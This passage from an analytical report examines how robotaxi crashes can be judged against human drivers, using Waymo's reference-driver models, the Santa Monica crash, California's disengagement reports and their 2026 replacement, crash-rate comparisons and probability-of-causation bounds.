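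NIEON calculates one response time and then carries out a standard maneuver. ReD goes through a cycle over and over as the situation changes:

1. **It updates its beliefs about the other vehicle.** ReD estimates position and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how quickly it seems to grow. Below a certain rate of growth it notices nothing, so it can be slow to detect that a distant car is braking.
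2. **It predicts what could happen next.** ReD generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and favors those that follow the rules of the road. If the vehicle breaks a rule, ReD gives more weight to other dangerous paths.
3. **It decides whether to change its plan.** The worse the current plan is likely to turn out, the faster ReD accumulates surprise. It replaces the plan when the total reaches a threshold.
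4. **It chooses a maneuver.** ReD compares a limited number of ways to brake, steer or accelerate. It tries to avoid a collision while also keeping its lane and speed and not braking or steering too harshly. Moving its foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

ReD can therefore brake at first and swerve later, once the other vehicle's path is clearer. Waymo also points out that ReD needs no human annotation, so no analyst has to judge when surprise begins. The model's designers still have to choose the surprise threshold and how much weight to give each of the modeled driver's goals.

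Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human data in three kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Human data | How ReD compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Earlier analyses of reaction times and braking | It reacted later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was greater, as people do |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | 21 or 22 simulator drivers in each of three versions, in Leeds, UK | It usually escaped in the same direction as people, and crashed often in the version where most of them crashed |
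| A car turns right into the driver's lane without yielding | 26 simulator drivers in each of two versions, in Guelph, Canada | Its median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of theirs |

The third comparison is the best evidence for the model, because the researchers adjusted ReD by hand to fit the other two and then left it unchanged for this one. The groups of drivers were small, though, and their reaction times varied more than ReD's. ReD also differed from the drivers in some details, such as typically starting to steer at least half a second later when the oncoming car entered the lane only slightly.

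ReD succeeds as a model of human drivers partly because it crashes in situations where people crash. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car conflict, it collided in 82% of simulations. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced that to 52%, which made it a better driver but a less accurate model of human drivers.

This makes ReD harder to use as a legal or regulatory standard. Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", but the simulator studies compare it with whoever took part. If most participants crashed, that shows the conflict was hard for people like them, but not whether they were as careful and competent as the law expects.

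Waymo also says that ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. That would address NIEON's main limitation, but the three comparisons with human data test only how ReD responds when another vehicle causes a conflict. The part of ReD that seeks information to reduce uncertainty made almost no difference to the results of those comparisons, although Schumann and colleagues show in other simulations that it affects the model's driving where visibility is limited.

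They also say that ReD needs further work to represent how drivers perceive a pedestrian stepping into the street ahead, and to handle several road users hidden behind objects. The Santa Monica crash involved a pedestrian who had been hidden behind a vehicle. ReD may eventually help judge crashes like that one, but its published tests don't yet cover them.

### Where the 14 mph came from

Waymo's announcement about the Santa Monica crash attributed the 14 mph figure to a "peer-reviewed model" without naming it. The model was almost certainly NIEON. The public broadcaster KQED quoted the statement in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026), with the words "peer-reviewed model" linked to Waymo's 2022 post introducing NIEON. The journal accepted the ReD paper only in May 2026, more than three months after the crash.

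Peer review of NIEON doesn't cover this simulation. Waymo's announcement omits the distance to the girl, the reaction time and the moment the surprise began, and outsiders can't check the result without them.

Much of the public argument was about whether Waymo should operate near schools. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that leaders of the labor group Teamsters California called for an indefinite suspension of the company's permit. Leonora Camner, a local parent and road-safety advocate, thought more Waymo cars would help make the streets safer for children, citing their consistent speeds and faster reactions. Billy Riggs, a professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that many human drivers speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. Riggs was in effect comparing the Waymo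 car with a typical driver, which NIEON doesn't represent.

### Reconstructing the comparison

The published speeds are enough for a rough reconstruction. It uses the formula for impact speed from the previous section, √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)), with *d* as the distance to the girl when she came into view and *t* as the delay before braking. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The car and the modeled human both brake at 8 m/s², which is close to NIEON's maximum.
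- The car begins to brake 0.3 seconds after the girl comes into view. Waymo has said only that it detected her immediately.
- The speeds are exactly 17, 6 and 14 mph, although Waymo gave them as approximations.
- The girl is a fixed obstacle, although she was in fact moving quickly across the road.

At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, the car travels 2.3 meters before it starts to brake. Slowing to 6 mph takes another 3.2 meters, so *d* is about 5.4 meters. The modeled human slows only to 14 mph, which takes 1.2 meters. The human therefore travels about 4.3 meters before braking, which takes 0.56 seconds. The human in Waymo's comparison starts to brake about 0.26 seconds later than the car.

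The assumed 0.3-second delay does not affect that difference, because if the car took longer to react, the girl must have been farther away, and the human's delay grows by the same amount. Weaker braking does affect it, and at 6 m/s² the difference would be 0.35 seconds. The formula also counts the time NIEON takes to reach full braking as part of the delay, so the modeled driver would actually react in a little less than 0.56 seconds.

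The same numbers can show what would have happened at other approach speeds if the girl had appeared at the same distance. The last column adds a driver who takes 1.1 seconds, Exponent's minimum in the Cruise case.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car (0.3 s) | Waymo's modeled human (0.56 s) | Slower human (1.1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 17 mph |
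| 15 mph | Stops | Hits at 10 mph | Hits at 15 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops | Stops | Hits at 8 mph |

The car's and modeled human's results at 17 mph match Waymo's figures because the calculation starts from them. The other results are estimates, but they show how much the comparison depends on the choice of driver. Waymo's car looks even better than the company claimed when compared with a slower human, but slightly worse when compared with the best physically possible driver, since braking 0.06 seconds sooner would have stopped the car before it reached her. A human who took over at 17 mph would have had to react faster than the car to avoid hitting her, so Waymo's claim that an attentive person would also have hit her at that speed is plausible.

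Changing the approach speed has a larger effect. At 10 mph, the same modeled human stops with more than 1.5 meters to spare, without reacting any faster. This result still holds if the car's delay was 0.5 seconds or if everyone brakes at 6 m/s². At 25 mph, the speed limit where the crash happened, the modeled human hits the girl before starting to brake.

Waymo's comparison therefore supports the claim that its car reacted better than an attentive human would have from the same speed. But because the simulated human starts at the AI's approach speed, the comparison can't show whether that speed was careful. To test that, someone would have to decide how fast a careful and competent driver would have passed the line of vehicles, and start the simulation early enough for the simulated driver to slow down.

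### What the federal investigators still have to decide

The two federal investigations can look at the driving that NIEON leaves out. NHTSA said in its opening notice that it expects to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings. The NTSB released its preliminary facts in March 2026 and had not announced a probable cause by September. NHTSA has separate inquiries into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, which it expanded in November by opening a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

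The agencies also describe the street differently, which affects what a careful driver would have expected. In its notice, NHTSA mentions a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles, and says the girl ran out from behind one of those vehicles. The NTSB, citing video, describes a queue of vehicles waiting at a stop sign. A driver who saw vehicles double-parked near a school at drop-off time would have had a strong reason to expect children to get out. A queue at a stop sign would have been a weaker warning, though the school would still have been a reason to slow down.

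## What do disengagement reports show about cause?

The record of the Santa Monica crash showed what the car did but not what a human would have done. In road tests of automated cars, it is often unknown what the AI would have done, because a test driver at the wheel takes over when something looks wrong. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during testing, made by the system or the test driver. From 2014 until 2026, California required companies to report disengagements every year and state their causes.

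### What a report had to contain

The old rule was section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. In cars with a test driver, it counted a switch to manual driving as a disengagement if there was a detected failure of the technology, or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. In driverless cars, it counted any deactivation that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required. For each disengagement, the company had to give:

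- the type of road or parking facility
- whether the car had a driver at the time
- who or what started the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
- a plain-language description of the facts that caused it, such as weather, traffic, construction or a collision

Companies also had to give the number of miles that each car drove in automated mode each month.

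The word "requires" makes the definition hard to apply. Safety required a takeover only if something bad would probably have happened without it, and the takeover prevents anyone from finding out whether it would have.

The last annual figures are in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025. That total leaves out commercial driving under deployment permits, for which companies did not have to report disengagements. A bill in the state legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required the reports for that driving too from July 2025, but the DMV's description shows that this never took effect.

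### Simulating the drive without the takeover

In a disengagement, the test driver may have prevented a collision or interrupted a maneuver that would have ended harmlessly, and the two can look much the same in a report. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it ends before anyone can see the outcome, as when a patient drops out of a medical trial.

Developers try to fill in the missing outcome by simulating the next few seconds with the software still driving. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does this:

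1. Waymo gives its software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and lets the software continue. For this study it used the version that had been running in the car, because later versions had benefited from lessons learned from the same events.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
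3. If they overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a modeled reaction, which can include braking or swerving after a delay.
4. If the two still touch, it estimates the severity of the impact from the speeds, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because, as in other replays, recorded road users can't react to what the simulated car does. Waymo based its models of their reactions on real collisions and near-collisions. Each model produces only one reaction to a given situation, so the simulations don't show what would have happened with an unusually slow or quick driver. The modeled reaction can also hide a software mistake. If the simulated car cuts someone off and the modeled driver brakes in time, the event doesn't count as a contact.

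In one case, someone was driving the wrong way at night, apparently impaired or very tired. Waymo assumed in its simulation that this driver would not react at all. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The assumption counted against Waymo's software, since a driver who swerved might have missed the car.

### Waymo's 47 contacts

The study covers 6.1 million miles with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Another 27 disengagements led to contact only when simulated without the driver's takeover. In two of the real contacts, the simulated impact was worse than the real one, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated,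 for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

In most of the actual contacts, another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, which a test driver can do little to prevent. The takeovers prevented most of the angled collisions, which are often more serious. Five of the eight most severe contacts, in which at least one vehicle's airbags deployed or would have, happened only in simulation. The real crashes alone therefore give a misleading picture of how the software would have crashed without a test driver.

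Schwall and colleagues attribute nearly all the contacts, including the eight most severe, at least partly to other people's mistakes or traffic violations. The software may also have been a cause. In the 27 cases with contact only in simulation, a human took over from the same position and avoided the collision. If the simulations are right, the cars would have collided had the software stayed in control. In four of these cases, the Waymo car was signaling and slowing for a right turn when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over each time, while the simulated software made the turn and collided. The other drivers were taking a risk, but four similar cases suggest that the software also had a weakness.

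Cases like these come unusually close to providing the human comparison that most crashes lack, but test drivers aren't typical drivers. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only job was to watch the road and the car. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than people driving normally. The 27 cases are also all successes, because a failed takeover would be counted among the real contacts. They show that an alert human could have avoided these collisions, but not how often an ordinary driver would have.

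The simulations are uncertain. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements that ended harmlessly in simulation might have led to a collision if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest giving each outcome a probability, as Nuro later did with its fractional collisions. Outsiders can't easily check the results because Waymo owns the models of other road users.

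More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since there were 29 contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. This count includes every switch to manual driving, even routine ones. In California, where the definition was narrower, Waymo reported only about one every 10,000 miles between December 2017 and November 2019, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). The roads were different too, but much of this nearly fiftyfold gap probably comes from the difference in definitions.

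### Sorting disengagements by cause

Researchers have often used the stated causes in California's reports to work out why automated cars fail. In an early report, Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, attributed 272 of its 341 disengagements to failures of the technology, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. This category included broken wires and strange sensor readings. In the other 69 cases, test drivers disengaged the system for safety reasons.

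California set no fixed categories for causes, so each group of researchers made its own. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarizes several of these studies. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that test drivers started about half of the Waymo disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016. Boggs and colleagues (2020) found that humans started a quarter of those in their sample of California reports. Overall, the studies attributed more than half of disengagements to system problems, including problems with perception, planning and decision-making. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a later analysis of reports from 2017 to 2021, which divided the factors into human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and road problems.

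These studies help identify common problems, but their percentages are not good estimates of how often each factor caused a disengagement. Knowing who started a disengagement doesn't tell us why it happened. A driver may take over because the software planned badly, and the software may hand over control because of heavy rain. The categories for causes also overlap. If another vehicle cuts in and the software reacts late, one company might blame the other driver and another might blame its own planning software. Both factors could be but-for causes, and people who choose one usually pick whichever seems more abnormal, just as they rarely name oxygen as the cause of a fire.

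How companies collect this information also affects what the reports show about cause. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes an application for test cars that prevents drivers from switching automated driving back on until they fill in a survey about the disengagement. Drivers answer soon after the event, when they remember it well, but they may not know what went wrong in the software and have a reason to finish quickly.

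*DRARL* (2025) proposes an automatic method for finding the cause of a disengagement. A computer model generates 1,000 possible next movements for each nearby road user. If the real movement had a probability below 0.01%, the method identifies that road user as the reason for the disengagement. In one scene with several parked and moving vehicles, it identified a vehicle that had unexpectedly started to overtake. This method is more consistent than asking drivers, but it looks for something unusual in the surroundings, so it may find nothing if the software mishandles an ordinary scene. Identifying the unusual vehicle also doesn't establish that the driver would have left the software in control without it.

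### Cautious drivers, lax drivers and easy roads

The number of disengagements depends on the test driver and the route as well as the software. Suppose the same software drives 100,000 miles in each of three tests. In the city, it gets into 40 difficult situations, 30 because it plans badly and 10 because another road user does something unexpected. Two of the 40 would end in a collision if the test driver did nothing.

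A cautious driver takes over in all 40 difficult situations. A lax driver takes over in only five, four of which involve another road user's behavior. One of those five would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't taken over. In the other dangerous situation, the lax driver collides because he leaves the software in control. On the freeway, a cautious driver meets only four difficult situations. The software causes one, and none would end in a collision.

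| | Cautious driver, city | Lax driver, city | Cautious driver, freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,500 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Share blamed on the software | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| Actual collisions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated collisions | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The software looks eight times better with the lax driver than with the cautious one, even though only the lax driver had a real collision. The main stated cause also changes from the software to other road users. Adding the actual and simulated collisions gives two for each city driver. This is the advantage of Waymo's approach over counting disengagements, provided the simulations are accurate, but the approach doesn't correct for the easier route.

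California's reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could use them to correct for routes by calculating separate rates for freeways and city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns about the missing road types and about differences in how companies report. Drivers may also take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the software stays the same. The lowest rate of any company fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but these problems make it hard to know how much of that drop came from better software.

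Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, Pony AI about 0.2 and Zoox about 0.6, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. Different policies on when to take over could produce a sixfold difference even with identical software. The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Even so, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists companies' miles per disengagement and calls the California data one of the most reliable long-term public sources on how dependable automated cars are.

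Tracking one company's cars over time is easier to defend if the company's routes and instructions to drivers stay much the same. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a collection of AI reliability data that includes the dates of disengagements and each car's monthly mileage, which make this analysis possible.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

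California adopted rules on April 28, 2026, that ended disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces it with reports on several kinds of event and on miles driven.

| Event | When a company testing cars has to report it |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that affects the driving |
| Immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene |
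| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher |
| Collision | The crash occurs in California and federal rules require a report |
| Police notice | An officer issues a notice for an alleged traffic violation |

The full name of the first category is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". It means a malfunction in the automated driving system or another part of the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The category also includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". The rules took effect the day they were adopted, according to *USA*, a notice from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The duty to report system failures began 120 days later, in late August.

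The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and have little direct connection with safety. According to the DMV's earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, companies were "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and argued that crash rates compared with those of human drivers were a more direct measure. The DMV agreed to their recommendation to drop disengagement reporting.

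There are good reasons to replace a measure that treats a test driver's caution as a sign of bad software. But the DMV exaggerates the old rule's scope in its justification. It describes the rule as applying to "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", whereas section 227.50 applied only to failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. Companies may have reported other deactivations, but the rule did not require them to.

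Some groups wanted to keep the disengagement figures. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) asked the DMV to require disengagement rates as well as rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilizations. Years earlier, when California proposed a standard form for disengagement reports, Consumer Watchdog called the reports critical to understanding the state of the technology. The Teamsters union has vowed legal action against the new regulations, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

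Apple had earlier proposed a different solution in a letter to the DMV, which was to count only takeovers needed to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. It complained that the reports contained subjective elements and that companies reported inconsistently. Apple's proposal would remove many routine disengagements, but it isn't as objective as Apple suggested, because someone still has to estimate whether there would have been a crash.

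### What companies still have to judge

The new rules have a fixed list of causes for system failures: software, hardware, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies and collisions. Companies also have to describe the cause in plain language. The list should make reports easier to compare, but several causes can apply to one event and the rules don't explain how to choose between them. The DMV can ask for more evidence, including camera footage and up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event.

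Under the old rule, a company had to report any takeover that was needed for safety, whatever the reason. Now it has to decide whether there was a malfunction, whether the malfunction made the system unreliable, and whether the driver took over in response to it. So it has to make a harder judgment, about cause, before it knows whether to report the takeover.

In cases like Waymo's four right turns, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned if the software was working as designed when it turned across the path of a passing vehicle. The definition's mention of "degraded" driving might cover such cases, but its wording is unclear. Companies that read the definition narrowly could leave out takeovers that prevented a collision, including some of the most useful evidence about their software's weaknesses.

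The rules require companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened, so a company can't leave out a failure just because its own simulation ended without a crash. This only helps once the company has accepted that there was a system failure.

The hard-braking reports depend much less on a company's judgment because their thresholds are numerical. They also cover events where no human took over, so the outcome of the AI's driving is known. But the 35-mph minimum excludes many city streets, including the one in Santa Monica where the Waymo car braked and hit the girl.

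## What can crash rates say about a single crash?

When California dropped disengagement reports, it accepted the companies' argument that crash rates measure safety more directly. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of use, which for cars usually means miles driven. Comparing the crash rates of an automated fleet and human drivers doesn't require a simulation or any assumption about reaction times. But the result describes a whole fleet, so someone explaining a single crash still needs a way to draw conclusions about that crash from the rates.

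### Matching human miles to robotaxi miles

Waymo publishes a comparison on its website and updates it regularly. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It then tries to make the two sets comparable:

1. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.
2. It weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile.
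3. It compares outcomes that both sources record fairly reliably, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Police records omit many of the minor bumps that Waymo has to report.
4. It corrects for human crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half.
5. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes.

The last step prevents a robotaxi from looking twice as dangerous as human drivers with the same record. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate is double the combined figure of one in 200.

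Waymo doesn't match for time of day when it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison is somewhat biased against robotaxis. Waymo also can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers like those in its reference driver models, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

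### Waymo's results after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
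| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figure for serious injuries comes from only about three Waymo crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58. With so few crashes, chance matters a good deal, and a standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the interval is roughly 79% to 85%. That interval doesn't allow for errors in the correction for unreported crashes, but without the correction Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

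The difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate is much larger for some types of crash than for others. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. In front-to-rear collisions, where a robotaxi can do less about a driver who hits it from behind, they had 88, compared with 169 expected.

### Insurance claims and an independent count

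The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims, according to Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a later study of 25.3 million miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent models, which typically have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars probably explains little of the difference.

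The studies count liability claims, in which someone wants the other side to pay, so their figures are more relevant to responsibility than a count of every crash. But people can file a claim before anyone has established who was at fault, and an insurer can settle a claim without considering what another driver would have done.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, did its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. To make the crashes comparable with police records, they asked of each one, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", ignoring the cost of the sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28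 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance.

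This approach relies on the researchers' judgment about what people would report, and Waymo still supplies the mileage data. But Teoh and colleagues' method differs enough from Waymo's that the two methods' agreement on the direction of the effect is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver.

The two studies differ much more on the size of the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest may be due to geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The years and data sources also differ. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than human drivers in both comparisons, but an investigator looking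 for a human crash rate for San Francisco would find estimates that differ fivefold.

### Crash reports without miles

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies don't have to report their miles. NHTSA acknowledges that manufacturers have this information and don't currently report it. Without mileage, researchers can't tell whether a company with 100 crashes has a better or worse record than one with 10. According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash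 Rates* (2023), they have to rely on whatever rates manufacturers choose to release.

The reports have other weaknesses. In *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, NHTSA warns that they may be incomplete or unverified, that companies can redact confidential information, and that one crash may have several reports. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before starting their analysis. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date aren't comparable.

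Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found several ways in which the reports could mislead someone who took them at face value:

- Waymo and Cruise described driverless cars differently. Waymo entered "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote one. A search for crashes with no operator between 2021 and 2024 finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company.
- Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. Companies often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself, so towing is a poor sign of a serious crash.
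- About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, and nobody inside an empty car can be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often human and automated crashes cause injuries.

On the last point, Waymo replies that its comparison counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes, which suggests that empty cars don't explain most of the advantage.

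Jang compares the share of crashes that each type makes up, which doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path and single-vehicle crashes each make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for humans. This method works for every company that files reports, but a small share of one type might only mean that the cars have many crashes of other types. It also doesn't estimate either of the two rates needed for the next step.

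### From two rates to one crash

The quantity that matters for a single crash is the probability of causation, which here is the chance that a human driver would have avoided the harm. Let *p* be the chance of harm on a trip when the AI drives and *q* the chance when a human does. In principle, every trip belongs to one of four groups, with shares *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

| Share of trips | If the AI drives | If a human drives |
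|---|---|---|
| *a* | Harm | Harm |
| *b* | Harm | No harm |
| *c* | No harm | Harm |
| *d* | No harm | No harm |

The AI's rate is *p* = *a* + *b* and the human rate is *q* = *a* + *c*. The probability of causation is *b*/*p*, the share of trips with harm by the AI on which a human would have avoided it. Crash data can provide *p* and *q*, but nobody can observe the sizes of the four groups because each trip has only one driver.

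One way around this is to assume that the AI never prevents a harm that a human would have caused. Then *c* is zero, *q* equals *a*, and *b* is simply the difference between the two rates. The probability of causation is

(*p* − *q*)/*p*

Without this assumption, one can still work out the smallest and largest values that *b* could have. The overlap *a* can't be larger than either *p* or *q*, and it can't be smaller than *p* + *q* − 1, or the four shares would add up to more than 1. Replacing *a* with *p* − *b* and dividing by *p* gives a range:

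max(0, (*p* − *q*)/*p*) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − *q*)/*p*)

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) showed that bounds of this kind are as narrow as the data allow without further assumptions. This version also requires comparable exposure: the AI and the human must drive trips with the same underlying dangers. If a company sent its robotaxis only down quiet streets, *q* would have to come from quiet streets too. Much of the work in these studies therefore goes into matching exposure.

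### A worse record and a better one

Suppose humans cause 10 harms in a million trips. One AI system causes 20 in a million comparable trips, and another causes two.

| | Harms with the AI | Harms with a human | Harms only the AI would have caused | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with twice the human rate | 20 | 10 | 10 to 20 | 50% to 100% |
| AI with one-fifth of the human rate | 2 | 10 | 0 to 2 | 0% to 100% |

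With the first system, a human would have avoided at least 10 of the 20 harms, because humans would have caused only 10 in total. The probability of causation is therefore at least one half. It is exactly one half if the system prevents none of those 10 harms, and 100% if it prevents all 10 and causes 20 others.

The second system is much safer, but its two harms could be of either kind. A human might have caused both, in which case the system prevented the other eight and introduced no new ones. Or the system might have prevented all 10 human harms and introduced two new ones, perhaps by misreading something that any person would have understood. The overall rates are the same in both cases. The simple formula doesn't help either, because its result is negative (−4). With comparable exposure, a system can have a lower rate than humans only if it prevents some harms, so the assumption behind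 the formula must be false.

If Waymo's comparison is accurate, its cars had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, a net reduction of 841. The cars may have prevented 841 crashes and had 183 that human drivers would also have had. Or they may have prevented all 1,024 and had 183 others that human drivers would have avoided. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the human rate would have produced 93, and the Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven. These rates are consistent with any probability from 0% to 100% that a typical human driver would have avoided that crash.

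More driving would give Waymo a more precise crash rate, but even after a billion miles the bounds would still be 0 and 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only if *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, and harms on the road are far too rare for that.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins made the general argument in the late 1980s, when people were using disease rates to decide whether an exposure such as radiation had caused a particular person's illness. Rates measure the net difference that an exposure makes across a population. They don't show how many people it harmed, because it may have protected others, or which people it harmed, so two populations with identical rates can differ in what caused the individual cases. Tian and Pearl cite Robins and Greenland for the point that rates have these limits even when the exposed and unexposed groups are perfectly comparable.

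A company's safety record, good or bad, therefore can't show whether its AI caused a given crash, though a bad enough record can make it likely that it did. The record can still guide the decision whether to allow robotaxis at all, because the total harm is the same whether the remaining crashes are new ones or ones that human drivers would also have had.

### What evidence from the crash adds

Using rates for circumstances like those of the crash can make the range much narrower. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derive tighter bounds by dividing the data according to other measured factors. For example, an AI might have one-fifth of the human crash rate overall but drive badly around roadworks.

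| | AI crashes | Human crashes | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 ordinary trips | 1 | 100 | 0% to 100% |
| 100,000 trips through roadworks | 20 | 5 | 75% to 100% |
| All trips, using only the totals | 21 | 105 | 0% to 100% |

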